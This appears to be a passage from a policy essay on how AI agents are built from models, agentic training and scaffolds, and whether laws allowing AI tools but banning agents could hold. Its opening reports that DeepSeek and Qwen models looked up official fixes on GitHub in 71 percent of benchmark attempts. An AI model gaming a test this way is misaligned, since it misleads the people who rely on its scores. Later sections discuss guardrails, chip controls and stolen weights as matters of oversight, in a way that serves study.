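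The newest scores may overstate the improvement. Vals AI's figures imply that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, run in mini-SWE-agent, solved about 40 of the 45 hardest problems. Liu and Han ran the same release in the same scaffold without web access, and it solved 22. Different settings may explain part of this gap, and models looking up the answers may explain some of it too. Liu and Han discarded their early runs after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts.

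The model makes a large difference even without web access. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-35B solved an average of 14 of the 45 hardest problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 22, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37.

### A two-by-two example

Running two models in each of two scaffolds makes it possible to compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the scaffold. The next table uses Liu and Han's results on the 45 hardest problems, averaged where runs were repeated.

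| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | Change from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.3% | 31.1% | +7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7% | 82.2% | +1.5 |
| Change from model | +57.4 | +51.1 | |

Switching the scaffold from Claude Code to mini-SWE-agent adds 4.6 points on average, while switching the model from Qwen to Opus adds 54.3, about twelve times as much. The scaffold's effect seems larger for Qwen than for Opus, but with only 45 problems this difference could be chance.

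The same calculation with two models from Zhang and colleagues gives the opposite answer.

| | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold | Change from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 65.5% | +13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 63.5% | +8.5 |
| Change from model | +2.5 | −2.0 | |

Here the better scaffold adds 10.8 points on average, while switching from GLM-5.1 to GPT-5.4 adds almost nothing. Which model scores higher depends on the scaffold.

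Both calculations are correct. The first compares a small open-weight model with one of the strongest available, in two competent scaffolds. The second compares two similar models in a bare scaffold and a much fuller one. The scaffold's share of performance depends on how much the scaffolds differ and how much the models differ, so no single percentage applies to agents in general.

Someone who can't get the best models might make up for being one release behind by using a better scaffold, but probably not for being several releases behind. On coding tasks, replacing one competent scaffold with another usually changes the score by less than 5 points, while each new model in Vals AI's table added between 1 and 14 points, most often 2 to 7. Across the scaffolds in Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.6-35B solved at most 15 of the 45 hardest problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36.

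## Can a model that was not trained to act be made into an agent?

Developers had already trained nearly all the models in those scaffold comparisons to use tools. Simple scaffolds may therefore have worked so well because that training had made the models into agents. If so, dividing the job into a scarce model and an easy scaffold leaves out the agentic training, which could be a hard step. The best test is to see how far a scaffold alone can get a capable model that has had no such training.

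### Early wrappers

In 2023 developers had little choice but to build agents from chatbots, because those were the models available. AutoGPT, the best-known wrapper of that year, had GPT-4 break a goal into steps, carry them out and decide what to do next. Such programs were easy to write, but on long tasks they often lost track of the goal or repeated the same step.

Scaffolds in 2024 gave the model much more help. The project page for *SWE-agent* describes a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and a check that rejected edits with syntax errors. SWE-agent's developers found that an agent without a carefully designed interface did much worse.

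A year later, the same team needed only a 100-line scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. They said earlier models had been good at little besides chatting, so they needed complicated scaffolds to do useful work. By 2025, companies were optimizing models for agentic coding. This explanation is plausible, but models improved in many other ways over the same period, so we can't tell from this history alone how much agentic training contributed.

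### Base models in an adapted scaffold

A base model has gone through only pre-training, so it continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned six open-weight base models into agents by changing only the scaffold.

The scaffold presented the history as a log of thoughts, commands and results, which resembles text in pre-training data. Each attempt began with three steps copied from a run by a finished model. The scaffold also gave a short hint if the model tried to submit its work without editing anything or kept repeating a command.

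With this help, the base models solved between 7 and 38 percent of SWE-bench Verified. On a sample of 100 problems, Qwen3.5-35B solved 4 percent when the log was in JSON, a rigid data format, but 33 percent when it was in the looser format Qin and colleagues chose. Few of the scaffold changes in the last section made that much difference to a finished model.

The next table compares two of the base models with their finished versions.

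| Share of attempts | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, finished | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 34% | 49% | 38% | 74% |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 32% | 64% | 28% | 57% |
| Explicitly submitted the work | 21% | 52% | 27% | 89% |
| Ended with no change to the code | 23% | 13% | 35% | 2% |

The finished models ran in the ordinary scaffold, so training may not account for the whole difference. The base models could often edit and test code, but they were bad at recovering from a failure and at finishing.

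Even these base models may not be a clean test, because developers now add agent data before post-training. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), ordinary pre-training text contains almost no agent interactions, but developers of coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next add a "midtraining" stage with hundreds of billions of tokens of long, agent-related material.

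Qin and colleagues have clearer evidence from one of Tencent's own models, because they knew what was in its training data. Before that data included any records of agents at work, the model solved 10 percent of the problems. It already wrote valid tool calls 97 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of its attempts produced a change that could be applied to the code. After the next stage of training, which introduced such records, it solved 27 percent.

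That stage also lengthened the text the model trained on from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000, which probably helped with long tasks. The 10 percent may be too high, since a finished model had supplied the first three steps. A scaffold alone can turn such a model into an agent, but the agent will perform poorly.

Two other comparisons suggest that agent data helps. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports that a small model did better on most agent benchmarks with agentic midtraining than without it, given the same post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised scores on three coding benchmarks by 3.5 to 7 points. Those gains are much smaller than Tencent's 17 points, perhaps because both versions of the model then received full post-training, which teaches some of the same skills.

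### How agentic training works

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) gives an unusually clear account of agentic training by an outside group. Together AI, a cloud company, and the open-source group Agentica started from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B and used only reinforcement learning. Each training step went as follows:

1. The system picked 64 programming problems from a collection of about 4,500. Each came with a project's code and a set of tests.
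2. The model made eight attempts at each problem, in 512 separate containers. It could run commands, search the code, edit files and declare itself finished.
3. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the tests passed within five minutes, and 0 otherwise.
4. The system compared each attempt with the other seven attempts at the same problem.
5. An algorithm adjusted the weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

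The comparison in the fourth step gives each attempt an "advantage":

A = the attempt's reward − the average reward of the other seven

If two of the eight attempts pass, each pass gets an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt will solve 57 percent of problems at least once in eight tries. With a 1 percent chance, that falls to 8 percent, and nearly all the computing is wasted. This may partly explain why, in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a model that had seen agent data in pre-training learned more stably from reinforcement learning, and reached a higher level, than one that had not.

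After 200 steps, or about 100,000 attempts, the score of Together AI's model on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23 to 42 percent. The model had also learned habits that nobody had specifically rewarded, such as trying unusual inputs and running a project's existing tests to check that a repair hadn't broken anything else. The plan to reproduce the error and check the repair in the earlier price list example was a habit of this kind.

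### What outside groups have achieved

Many groups use a cheaper method, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger agent's runs. *SWE-smith* (2025), from the team behind SWE-agent, inserted bugs into real code, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix them, and trained an open-weight model on about 5,000 of those runs, according to LogicStar's *Scaling Distillation for Agentic Coding*.

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) simplified this further. They gave a stronger open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air, a randomly chosen function and asked it to fix a vaguely described problem there. The model then wrote a description of its change and tried to reproduce the change from that description. Runs that failed to reproduce it were about as useful for training as runs that succeeded. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong attempt can show how to turn an intention into an edit.

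The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified. They are only roughly comparable, because the groups used different scaffolds and context lengths.

| Project | Starting model | Before | After | Training material | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-smith* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 10% | 40% | 5,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $2,600 |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | 23% | 42% | 4,500 problems with tests | $18,000 |
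| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 24% | 47% | 16,000 runs by GLM-4.5-Air | $1,500–3,000 |

The costs use Shen and colleagues' prices, including $2 per hour for an H100 chip. The researchers reached 49.5 percent with a stronger model to imitate.

Others have reached higher scores with more training data. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* raised the same Qwen3-32B to 59.4 percent by training it on 155,000 successful runs from a much larger Qwen model. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a rise from 22 to 64 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size.

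Shen and colleagues' project resembles the Nth Country Experiment more closely than mini-SWE-agent does. It began with a small team and 32 chips. Dettmers (2026), a co-author of its paper, writes that he had switched fields to work on coding agents. His early work raised the share of tasks solved by a model with 8 billion weights from 0 to 24 percent, so even a model that solved nothing at first could become a modest agent.

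But these newcomers could copy GLM-4.5-Air, which had already been trained to act. Their costs don't include that training, just as *SWE-smith*'s don't include Claude's. Together AI's result is better evidence that an outside group can do this training itself, since its final model was trained without a teacher model.

Most of the starting models already had some ability to act as agents. A model that solves 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified has learned something about using tools, and Shen and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B partly because it was better at using tools than its predecessor. So these projects mostly show how to turn a weak agent into a much better one.

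Agentic training can also make a model worse. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a method that raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 49 to 64 percent. The standard method, applied to the same model and training problems, lowered the score from 49 to 39 percent. Together AI tried two other collections of problems and saw little improvement. So the work takes some know-how, and the published costs leave out many failed attempts.

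### When general training is the problem

A pair of models shows what happens when agentic training is ample but general training is weak. *Introducing talkie* describes one model trained only on text written before 1931 and a twin trained on the modern web.

A developer then trained both models on agent runs from *SWE-smith*'s data, using 100,000 runs for the pre-1931 model. That model solved 4.5 percent of 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified when run in mini-SWE-agent, according to its page, *talkie-1930-coder*. Its modern twin solved 5.75 percent, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder*. The difference could be due to chance.

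It is remarkable that a model whose general training included nothing about computers could fix any software, but both scores are poor for models with 13 billion weights. The same developer trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights in a similar way, using 400,000 runs. Its score rose from 4.0 to 26.8 percent, according to the page for a smaller model in the same series, *mini-coder-1.7b*. The extra runs may explain some of the gap, but the quality of Qwen's general training probably explains more. Agentic training seems to draw out ability that a model already has from general training, and it can't do much for a model that has little.

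### What it costs compared with the original training

Alibaba hasn't published what Qwen3-32B cost to train, but a rough estimate is possible. It said that it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4.8 million hours for this, or $9.6 million at $2 an hour. Together AI's run took about 9,200 chip-hours, roughly one five-hundredth as much. Shen and colleagues' 16,000 runs took about 1,500 hours, less than one three-thousandth as much. Even if the estimate of 4.8 million hours is off by a factor of two or three, both efforts would still have taken less than 1 percent as much time.

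Smaller models need even less computing power. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) trained a 9-billion-weight Qwen model by reinforcement learning on one eight-chip server, in one to two days per run. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used more, training a 14-billion-weight model on 64 older A100 chips for six to eight days.

A company that wants a leading agent spends far more. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company behind the coding tool Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot with about a trillion weights. It trained the model further on a large body of code, then applied reinforcement learning in copies of Cursor. The system could start more than 500 containers a second.

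For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the same starting model and used 25 times as many artificial tasks. Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, reads Cursor's launch graphic as showing that about 85 percent of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own training. If that is right, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the original model. The figure is a blogger's reading of a chart, and it includes extra training on code as well as agentic training. Even so, it suggests that a leading agent costs more to train than the few thousand dollars needed for a modest one.

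Frontier developers say little about how they divide their compute. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. Both figures are old for this field, and both include training in reasoning as well as in using tools. Still, they show that by 2025 post-training was no longer a minor use of compute at the frontier.

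### Training a model with its own scaffold

A developer that controls both the model and the scaffold can train them together. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this gives companies such as Anthropic an advantage. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and then adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, and outsiders can't easily copy the result because training a new model from scratch on their own scaffold would cost too much. Gundlach and colleagues call this speculation. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, but the researchers can't tell from their data whether joint training is the reason.

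Cursor's results give the idea some support. The next table compares Kimi K2.5 with the model that Cursor made from it.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Composer 2, in Cursor's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | – | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 8.6 points higher than Kimi, the model it was trained from, when both ran in Cursor's scaffold, but less than a point higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi. Much of the gain may therefore have come from fitting the model to the scaffold. The largest improvement was on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers. But on Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 beat both Cursor's and Moonshot's scores for Kimi by more than 10 points, so it had also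 become a better agent in general.

Joint training can also teach the model to do work that the scaffold would otherwise do. Cursor trained Composer 2 to summarize its own history when it ran short of context, by rewarding summaries that led to a successful result. This caused fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than having the scaffold prompt it for a summary. At one point the model stopped using its other tools and relied only on the terminal, and Cursor says it sometimes added rewards to correct such behavior. The specialized tools seem to have mattered more for the product than for solving the tasks.

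The argument for a lasting advantage has two weaknesses. First, Claude Opus 5.5 did as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code in Liu and Han's tests, so any benefit from joint training carried over to a scaffold that anyone can download. Second, Cursor fitted an open-weight model to its own scaffold instead of training a model from scratch, and the result, Composer 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Outsiders can't do the same with a closed model such as Claude, because they would need its weights.

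Gundlach and colleagues add that if a model and its scaffold depend closely on each other, a thief who steals only one of them gains less. But a thief with the weights and enough chips could retrain the model for another scaffold, as Cursor did with Kimi.

### Three parts instead of two

The evidence fits a three-part division of how agents are built better than a two-part one. General training gives a model its knowledge and reasoning, agentic training teaches it to pursue a task over many steps, and the scaffold connects it to tools.

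General training is like enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel, and agentic training is like enriching that fuel to weapons grade. Both kinds of training change the model itself, as enrichment changes the uranium, while the scaffold corresponds to weaponization. Agentic training's share of the work is much less predictable than the final share in enrichment, where going from reactor fuel to weapons grade always takes about a third of the work. Agentic training took about 0.2 percent of the total compute for Together AI's model. For Composer 2.5, agentic training and the extra training on code together took perhaps 85 percent.

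The main results point to different long poles, in the loose sense of the part that was holding the agent back.

| Result | Part holding the agent back |
|---|---|
| Base Qwen3.5-35B goes from 4% to 33% with a better log format | Scaffold |
| Tencent's model goes from 10% to 27% after a stage with agent data | Agentic training, or context length |
| Qwen3-32B goes from 23% to 42% by reinforcement learning | Agentic training |
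| The pre-1931 model solves 4.5% after 100,000 agent runs | General training |
| Opus 5.5 does equally well in two very different scaffolds | Not the scaffold |

A better scaffold helped most when the model had no agentic training, which is consistent with the rationale for mini-SWE-agent. The scaffold rarely limits models that have had such training.

The order of the work also differs from a bomb program's. Designers can work on a weapon while the material is still in production, but agentic training needs a model that has finished most of its general training and a scaffold for it to practice in:

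T = max(T_general, T_scaffold) + T_agentic

Any time saved on agentic training therefore always makes the agent ready sooner. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has a T_general of almost zero and can write a scaffold in days, so agentic training will usually take the longest unless the model's developer has already done it. Together AI's final run took six days, not counting the time it spent preparing problems and running failed experiments.

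A company that wants to lead the field can't skip general training so easily. *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced that Cursor was working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much total compute. Cursor evidently thought it needed a better model to start from, even after putting so much agentic training into Kimi K2.5.

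## What follows for rules that would allow AI tools and forbid agents?

A government that wants the benefits of AI but fears agents might let people use models as tools and forbid them to run agents. Under such a rule, a chatbot could still write the Lisbon itinerary, but nobody could connect it to a program that books the flights and the hotel on its own. If models are like fissile material and scaffolds are like weapon designs, the nuclear comparison suggests an argument about where the rule should apply:

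1. Control works best at the long pole.
2. The trained model is the long pole in making a capable agent, and the scaffold is easy.
3. A ban on scaffolds alone therefore cannot hold.
4. So the rule must cover training, weights, access to models or inference compute.

### Is the long pole the best place for control?

A control that slowed only weapon design would not delay a program that was still waiting for its fissile material, because a step with slack can be delayed without delaying the whole project.

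The step that takes longest can still be a poor place for control. Someone who downloads an open-weight model that its developer has already trained to act has only the scaffold left to build, so the scaffold is the longest remaining step. Banning scaffolds would achieve little, because writing one takes days and leaves outsiders nothing to detect. To be a good place for control, a step has to take a long time and be something outsiders can see or block.

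New technology can remove those advantages. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They warn that one breakthrough making training cheaper could cause instability.

The gas centrifuge was a breakthrough of that kind, but it did not produce dozens of nuclear states. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, US defense secretary Robert McNamara expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, and many others soon afterwards as costs fell. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent this, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Control of material is therefore probably only part of the reason there are so few nuclear powers. A rule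 against agents would also have to work on companies and individuals, who have less to fear from a neighbor's reaction than a state does.

### Is the model the hard part?

The evidence supports the claim that the trained model is the hardest part of an agent to make, as long as "model" includes agentic training. Scaffolds are quick to write, and on coding tasks the choice between competent scaffolds usually makes little difference.

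Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the abilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from their scaffolds and the computing power used to run them, as well as from their models. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, which did better on many tasks when it had more time to think. This example supports their point about computing power much more than their point about scaffolds, because o1 learned to reason this way through reinforcement learning, which is part of training.

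They conclude that a law should not depend on how much compute a developer used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Together AI made a coding agent from Qwen3-32B, which took only about a fourteenth of that compute to train, by the estimate in the last section.

### Can a ban on scaffolds hold?

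A ban could not keep scaffolds away from people willing to break the law, because they could write a simple one themselves or use one of the many copies already in circulation.

But a law can work even when it is easy to break. Most people who use agents get them from companies, and companies with offices and bank accounts tend to obey the law. If a government banned the sale of agents, products such as Claude Code and Codex would disappear from its market, and far fewer people would use agents.

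Whether this would be enough depends on the purpose of the ban. It might satisfy a government worried mainly about jobs or frequent small accidents, but it would not satisfy Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that humans could lose control if even one person released one capable agent without safeguards.

The ban's scope would also be hard to define. Someone who copies each command from a chatbot into a terminal and pastes back the result is doing the scaffold's job by hand. Lawmakers could allow scaffolds that require a person to approve every step, but Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission requests, so this requirement might add little oversight.

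### What nuclear inspectors count and what governments keep secret

Civilian nuclear power is the closest precedent for allowing tools and forbidding agents. A state may enrich uranium for reactor fuel, which takes two thirds of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, as long as it doesn't build a bomb. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that IAEA inspectors visit civilian sites to check that states without nuclear weapons do not move nuclear material to military use. The inspectors count and measure the material, and this method would work just as well if every bomb design were public.

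Governments classify the designs anyway. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a government secret. This "born secret" doctrine is why the physicists at Livermore needed clearances for their own work. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* contrasts it with the rule for other classified information, which becomes secret only when an official classifies it. People who pass on born-secret information risk prison if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop them in advance.

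It did so in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how to build a hydrogen bomb. Its writer, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and officials. The government conceded that the individual facts were public but argued that putting them together was dangerous. A judge blocked the article, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case later that year, after a Wisconsin newspaper had printed similar information, so no appeals court ever ruled on the doctrine.

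Secrecy helps mainly when control of material has failed. If a group steals enough plutonium for a bomb, its T_material is almost zero, and weaponization time determines when the bomb is ready. Keeping designs secret lengthens that time, though the Nth Country Experiment suggests not by much for a team of good physicists.

Zhang and Henderson think the born-secret doctrine could apply to AI. If the public can extract secret weapons information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be born secret. A company can filter a closed model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Zhang and Henderson also consider an AI system that reconstructs a nuclear secret by doing research with tools. Such an agent could do what Morland did and produce a secret that was in neither its weights nor its scaffold.

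The doctrine would be a poor legal basis for a general ban on agents because it covers nuclear information. It might stop the release of a model that can explain how to design a bomb, but it wouldn't apply to a model that is merely good at booking hotels or breaking into computers.

Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, made a similar point in 1976. He designed a bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified the design. He wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

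### Guarding chips and weights

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license listing the chips and the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations, aided by tamper-evident cameras in data centers. The chips could also check their own location by measuring signal delays, and could stop working unless they regularly received a new authorization.

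They also suggest chips that allow inference but require permission for training. These could help a government that wants to allow tools but forbid agents, because people could run a model but not give it agentic training without permission. The chips would not stop people from running a model that already had such training, since a chip does the same kind of arithmetic for a chatbot as for an agent.

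Hendrycks and colleagues recommend securing model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the world's strongest intelligence services. They think stopping those services would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also judged that AI projects were far from secure enough to withstand a state. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about public release, which nobody can reverse, and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

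One case for controlling chips rests on a correlation of over 95 percent between a model's training compute and its benchmark scores. That argument applies better to frontier companies than to followers, who have caught up within months on much smaller budgets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, but notes that releasing a model's weights, which lets others skip the training, has no obvious parallel in nuclear history.

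In their AI Frontiers article against the nuclear comparison, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn object to the whole approach. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. They think AI has no such input. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make ones as good.

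They add that even the crudest nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI grows gradually with its quality, so withholding the best models still leaves others with useful ones. They would rather strengthen existing institutions and develop standards for AI, following the example of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

These are strong arguments against trying to stop the spread of AI in general. They are weaker against the narrower goal of keeping a new and dangerous ability from terrorists for a few months, since Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay the spread of a technology. Standards bodies could make agents more reliable, but they are not designed to stop people from getting a technology.

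### Building models that are not agents

Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a technical way to separate tools from agents. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. They divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. They believe a dangerous agent needs all three. The Scientist AI would have no goals and very limited affordances.

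The Scientist AI's proponents acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent. A program could run the same basic loop as every agent scaffold by asking the Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and including the result in the next question.

They say people can also make a language model pursue goals this way without instruction training. Qin and colleagues tested something close to this with base models, and the conversion worked but produced weak agents. A Scientist AI might do worse, since it gives probabilities rather than commands, or better, if it were much more accurate about which actions succeed, but nobody can tell without building one.

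Bengio and colleagues would use the Scientist AI as a guardrail on itself. It would estimate the chance that a question or answer leads to harm, and the system would withhold any answer above a set level of risk. This would work while the developer runs the system, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures cannot solve the problem alone and that laws and treaties are also needed.

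A bill now before the US Congress would ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so, according to a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty.

A similar clause in a rule against agents would stop people from evading it by selling the model and the scaffold separately. But it would also ban most of the tools the rule is supposed to allow, because a model with agentic training needs only about 100 lines of code to become an agent. Even without that training, someone can turn a suitable open-weight model into a modest agent for a few thousand dollars. Lawmakers would have to decide how much work still counts as "easily".

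The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to automate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, such as deceiving humans or modifying its own functions. Reason argues that this would outlaw today's frontier models, since the sponsors say current models can automate research. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. Both could be right, because weaker models might have none of the six traits.

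A rule that lists forbidden abilities doesn't have to define an agent, but inspectors still have to test for those abilities, and the result depends on the scaffold they use. As GLM 5.1's failed patches showed, a bad scaffold can hide most of a model's ability, so an inspector who used one could mistake a capable agent for a harmless tool.

### Regulating companies and preparing for harm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models or uses. Their sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development, and they estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A regulator could then look at how a company guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its models internally. The regulator would not need a legal definition of an agent, and companies change more slowly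 than models.

This approach would cover most of the places in the United States where frontier training happens. It would not cover outsiders who turn a finished model into an agent, since they spend far less than $1 billion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that it would. They see its main purpose as helping the government and the public understand the risks of frontier AI, and they leave room for other kinds of regulation.

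The last step of the opening argument also assumes that the government wants to prevent agents, when it could instead try to limit the harm they do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favor many kinds of defense and call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

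The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives examples of resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic biology, paying people to report software flaws, and using AI to test the security of hospitals and power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that truly enforcing nonproliferation would require restricting open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones. They fear this would give governments lasting control over what people may publish. But they admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

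Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues in large part about whether defenders can keep up. Hendrycks and colleagues say attackers have the advantage in biology and against infrastructure, because vaccines take a long time to develop and many operators are slow to install security fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that automated tools have for years been better than humans at finding software flaws, and that defenders have made them a core part of their work.

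Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks before users had received the updates, which supports the worry about slow fixes. But the two approaches can work together, because if controls delay the spread of a dangerous ability by six months, defenders have six months to prepare.

### Four cases

How well a rule against agents could work depends on who holds capable weights and whether the models the law permits have had agentic training. These two conditions give four cases.

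| Capable weights | Agentic training in permitted models | What a violator still needs | What an inspector could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely held | No | Stolen weights, agent data, know-how, chips and a scaffold, or just an account and a scaffold for a weak agent | Training records, test results, customers' requests |
| Closely held | Yes | An account and a scaffold | Customers' requests |
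| Widely available | No | Agent data, know-how, some chips and a scaffold | Very little, unless the chips report training |
| Widely available | Yes | A scaffold and chips to run the model | Large data centers, and harm after it happens |

The rule would be strongest if a few companies held the weights and did no agentic training. Inspectors could examine the training data, though they would have to look closely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests limiting code to 5 percent of a model's training data as one way to prevent AI that can automate AI research.

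A percentage limit would be much less useful for agent data. *SWE-smith* used about 5,000 agent runs. If each had 30,000 tokens, they would total 150 million, or 0.0004 percent of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3. Inspectors would need to search the training data for agent runs, or test the finished model in a good scaffold.

Thieves could still copy the weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes models that can run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen copy harder to use.

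If the companies' models have had agentic training, a customer needs only an account and a scaffold to run an agent. Enforcing the rule then depends on the companies that sell access. An agent's requests often look different from a conversation, because each one contains the result of the last command and may arrive within seconds of the previous reply. A company could refuse such requests or accept them only from customers it has vetted, and an inspector could audit its records.

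Customers could disguise their requests or spread them over many accounts. Anthropic traced Moonshot's distillation, so companies can detect very large-scale misuse, at least afterwards. A single agent that makes 20 requests to repair a program would be far harder to notice.

If capable weights are widely available without agentic training, a violator can add that training. Together AI's agentic training run used about 64 chips for six days. At 1.5 kilowatts each, those chips would draw about 96 kilowatts, compared with 75 megawatts for the frontier cluster in the earlier example. Inspectors who watched only large data centers would miss a run that small. Chips that block unauthorized training might prevent such runs, but the chips already in use would also need that feature.

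*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also proposes developing models that nobody can fine-tune to unlock dangerous abilities. If such methods could block training a model to act as an agent, they would help most with models trained without agent data. But this case is largely hypothetical in 2026, because developers already include agent data in leading open-weight models. Even if every developer stopped, the existing models and public collections of agent runs would remain.

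The situation in late 2026 is closest to the last case, in which anyone can download a capable model that can already act as an agent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that someone who wanted to automate forbidden research would usually need both a capable model's weights and unmonitored chips. Since the weights are already available to anyone, only the chips are left to control.

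By the earlier estimate, 40 agents can run on 16 chips, which draw about 24 kilowatts, and inspectors are unlikely to find them. Running 100,000 agents would take 40,000 chips and about 60 megawatts. That much power use is hard to hide, but inspectors would still need the operator's records to tell agents from chatbots. A government could therefore limit very large numbers of agents, but it would have to rely on punishment and resilience against small groups.

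A single release or theft can make closely held weights available to everyone, and this can't be reversed. Even without either, open-weight models catch up within months. A rule that works only while a few companies hold the weights would therefore stop working for any given ability within about a year, unless governments also prevented open releases. The United States could not prevent them alone, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.
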